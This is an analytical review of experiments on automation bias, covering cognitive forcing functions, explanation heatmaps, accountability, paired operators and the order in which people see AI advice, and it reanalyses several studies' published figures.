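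*Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 12 radiologists read knee scans with help from an AI. When the radiologists gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, heatmaps explaining the AI's diagnosis made them more likely to give up a right answer for a wrong one. Among the less specialised radiologists, final accuracy was 84% without heatmaps and 73% with them, but there were only four people in this group. Cabitza and colleagues suggest that explanations increase trust whether or not the advice is right. This is plausible, but they calculated "trust" and "distrust" from the radiologists' answers, so they measured reliance rather than trust itself.

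### Forcing people to think first

None of these remedies makes people check the automation's advice, but *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that at least make them pause. The study showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but in a quarter of the questions it missed the main source of carbohydrates.

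Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Others had to click a button to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer the question themselves before seeing it. Buçinca and colleagues call these three designs cognitive forcing functions and found no significant differences between them, so the table combines their results. The figures for questions where the AI was right are estimates from the published averages.

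| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Identified it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Identified it when the AI was right (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions from 64% to 48%. None of the three designs gave people new information about the AI's accuracy. Trust was slightly lower with forcing (3.72 out of 5, compared with 3.91), but the difference was not statistically significant.

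Lower trust is very unlikely to explain the whole improvement. Trust fell by 0.19 points and errors fell by 16 percentage points, so a one-point fall in trust would have to reduce errors by 84 percentage points. Even if trust really fell by 0.4 points, about the largest fall plausible given the data, a one-point fall would have to reduce errors by 40 percentage points. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something else, probably from people working out more of the answer themselves.

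Buçinca and colleagues write that people trusted and liked the more effective designs less. The average ratings hardly support this, since the only one that clearly differed between the designs with immediate suggestions and those with forcing was how complex the system seemed. Individuals who trusted the AI more followed more of its wrong suggestions, but they rated their trust only afterwards, as in Skitka's and Goddard's experiments.

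This is good evidence that a lack of thought causes some of these errors, at least among online workers paid about $2.50 for a 15-minute task. It doesn't rule out overtrust. A person who has already settled on rice as the main source of carbohydrates has something to weigh against the AI's suggestion, which could protect her even if she overtrusts the AI. Cognitive forcing also undid less than half of the harm. With it, participants identified the right ingredient in 27% of the questions where the AI was wrong, compared with 49% for people with no AI. Overtrust could explain the remaining errors, but so could people waiting 30 seconds without thinking about the meal.

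If the shortcut explanation is right, we might expect forcing to work best on people who dislike mental effort, as they are the most likely to skip it otherwise. Buçinca and colleagues report that people who enjoy thinking benefited more, but this depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who identified the right ingredient from 8% to 29% among people who enjoy thinking, and from 9% to 26% among the others. The gap between the groups was clearer only when participants also had to choose the best replacement.

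### The cost in good advice

Cognitive forcing did not improve overall accuracy, which was 57% with it and 56% without. By the estimates in the table, people gained 19 percentage points on the questions where the AI was wrong but lost about five on the questions where it was right. There were three times as many questions of the second kind, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. The stricter measure, which also required the best replacement, implies a similar loss where the AI was right.

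If these estimates are right and don't depend on the AI's accuracy, forcing improves decisions only when the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, forcing would prevent about one error per 100 decisions and cause nearly five. The threshold is very uncertain, because the estimated loss on good advice is small enough that it could be due to chance. A hospital that measured only how often its doctors followed wrong advice would count forcing as a success whether or not it improved decisions overall.

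The balance also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A doctor who misses a cancer because the software missed it may do far more harm than one who orders an unnecessary scan. A remedy that prevented such misses could then be worthwhile even if it reduced the total number of right decisions.

Romeo and Conti conclude from their review that it is better to increase user engagement than to provide explanations, because greater effort to verify has reduced complacency. Buçinca's experiment supports this if the goal is to reduce automation bias. In Kupfer's experiment, extra checking didn't guarantee better decisions, although participants who opened more of the applicants' pages tended to choose better, with correlations of up to 0.49.

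### Accountability and a second person

Holding people accountable is another way to get them to check the system's output. It gives them no information about the system's reliability, so if it reduces errors, it probably does so by making them try harder. Experiments have had mixed results on whether it works.

According to Kupfer and colleagues, Skitka's group found that students in a flight simulation checked the automation more and made fewer errors when they were responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. But when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied professional pilots, they found that imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who *felt* accountable, whether or not the experimenters had held them accountable, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability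 on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also bases its conclusion on people who felt accountable.

An employer can't simply make people feel accountable. The pilots who felt accountable may have been more careful to begin with and would have double-checked anyway. The pilots in the control group may also have felt fairly accountable already, because their profession holds them responsible for their passengers' lives, and that would have left the experimenters little room to increase the feeling.

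Reminding participants of their responsibility in Kupfer's experiment made them feel more responsible, but it had no significant effect on their checking or their choices. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that even the control group may have felt some responsibility, because people in experiments expect to be evaluated. Another possible reason they give is that earlier research suggests people perform better when they are held accountable for how they decide, but not when they are held accountable for the result. A law that makes a reviewer responsible for the final decision might therefore achieve less than one that requires her to record what she checked.

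Skitka also tested whether a second person reduces errors. In 48 of the 96 crews, one student flew alone. In the others, a co-pilot helped watch for problems while doing multiplication exercises, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as the students who flew alone.

The pairs of students made more errors than one would expect if the two had checked independently. All crews together averaged 3.25 commission errors out of six, or 54%. If each member of a pair had separately had a 54% chance of missing a problem, both would have missed it only 29% of the time, and the pair would have made about 1.8 errors. The experiment was probably large enough to detect an improvement of that size.

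Pairs may do badly because each person leaves the checking to the other, which psychologists call social loafing. Overtrust could also explain the result, if both students thought too highly of the aid and so ignored the same contradictions. The AI Act's rule that two people must separately confirm a biometric match may work better, since each has to reach their own decision, while Skitka's co-pilots only had to speak up.

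### Judging before or after seeing the output

Researchers can also vary whether people see the advice before or after they make their own judgment. If people are assigned to the two groups at random, both groups should begin with about the same trust in the system. A difference in their errors would then have to come from something other than initial trust, such as anchoring or a lack of independent thought.

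*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) used this design in a task about criminal guilt. Its first experiment had 150 lay participants from Spain, more than Romeo and Conti's review reports. Each participant read three cases, each with seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. A supposed AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and in the third case its rating contradicted the witnesses. Half the participants confirmed or changed the AI's rating and then gave their own judgement. The others gave their own judgement first.

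Agudo and colleagues found that an AI's wrong rating made people less accurate, particularly if they saw it before judging. Part of this result is unsurprising, because the people who judged first hadn't yet seen the rating. The comparison shows that wrong advice can sway people even when seven witnesses contradict it, but it is weaker evidence that judging first protects people from advice they see later.

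Agudo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Green and Chen on pretrial risk, in which people predicted most accurately when they made their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's and could then revise it. Similarly, Columbia DBMI reports that physicians deferred more to advice they saw first.

Cabitza and colleagues came to a different conclusion. Besides the 12 radiologists, they tested 44 cardiology residents and specialists, who each read 20 electrocardiograms. The simulated AI was right about 80% of the knee scans and 70% of the electrocardiograms. These are the results without explanations:

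| Readers | Accuracy without AI | Own answer first, then AI | AI first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrocardiograms, novices | 45% | 63% | 83% |
| Electrocardiograms, experts | 66% | 68% | 82% |
| Knee scans, lower expertise | 77% | 84% | 81% |
| Knee scans, higher expertise | 81% | 85% | 85% |

Cabitza and colleagues report that seeing the AI's output first led to higher accuracy in both experiments. Their table shows no such advantage for the knee scans. The overall difference came from the scans with heatmaps, because the heatmaps lowered accuracy only when the radiologists had answered first.

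The advantage for the electrocardiograms is too large to explain easily. Novices were right 45% of the time alone, and the AI was right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, at least one of them would be right in about 83% of cases. To score 83%, the novices would have had to choose the right answer almost every time they and the AI disagreed, which people in other experiments do not do. Each order had different readers, and those who saw the AI's answer first never gave an unaided answer, so they may have been better at reading electrocardiograms. Cabitza and colleagues suggest instead that seeing the advice early helped readers to understand the case.

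Total accuracy is also a poor measure of automation bias because it rises when people accept more good advice. Pesapane's experiment allows a more direct comparison. Breast radiologists followed 36.1% of the wrong recommendations when they saw the AI's advice first, and changed a right answer to a wrong one in 33.9% of cases when they saw it second.

The order seems to make almost no difference here, but the two percentages measure different things. A radiologist who sees the AI's answer first and chooses the same wrong category might have chosen it without the AI, so 36.1% probably overstates the AI's influence. A radiologist who answers first can abandon a right answer only if she gave one, but the second percentage is a share of all the altered cases, including those she had already got wrong, so it understates how often she abandoned a right answer. Answering first may therefore not have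 protected these radiologists at all.

Answering first can also make people too attached to their own answer. The dermatologists in Küper's experiment all answered before seeing the AI, and they kept most of the wrong answers it could have corrected. In Cabitza's experiment, the novices who read the electrocardiogram first had a final score of 63% correct, but they could have scored 70% by copying the AI.
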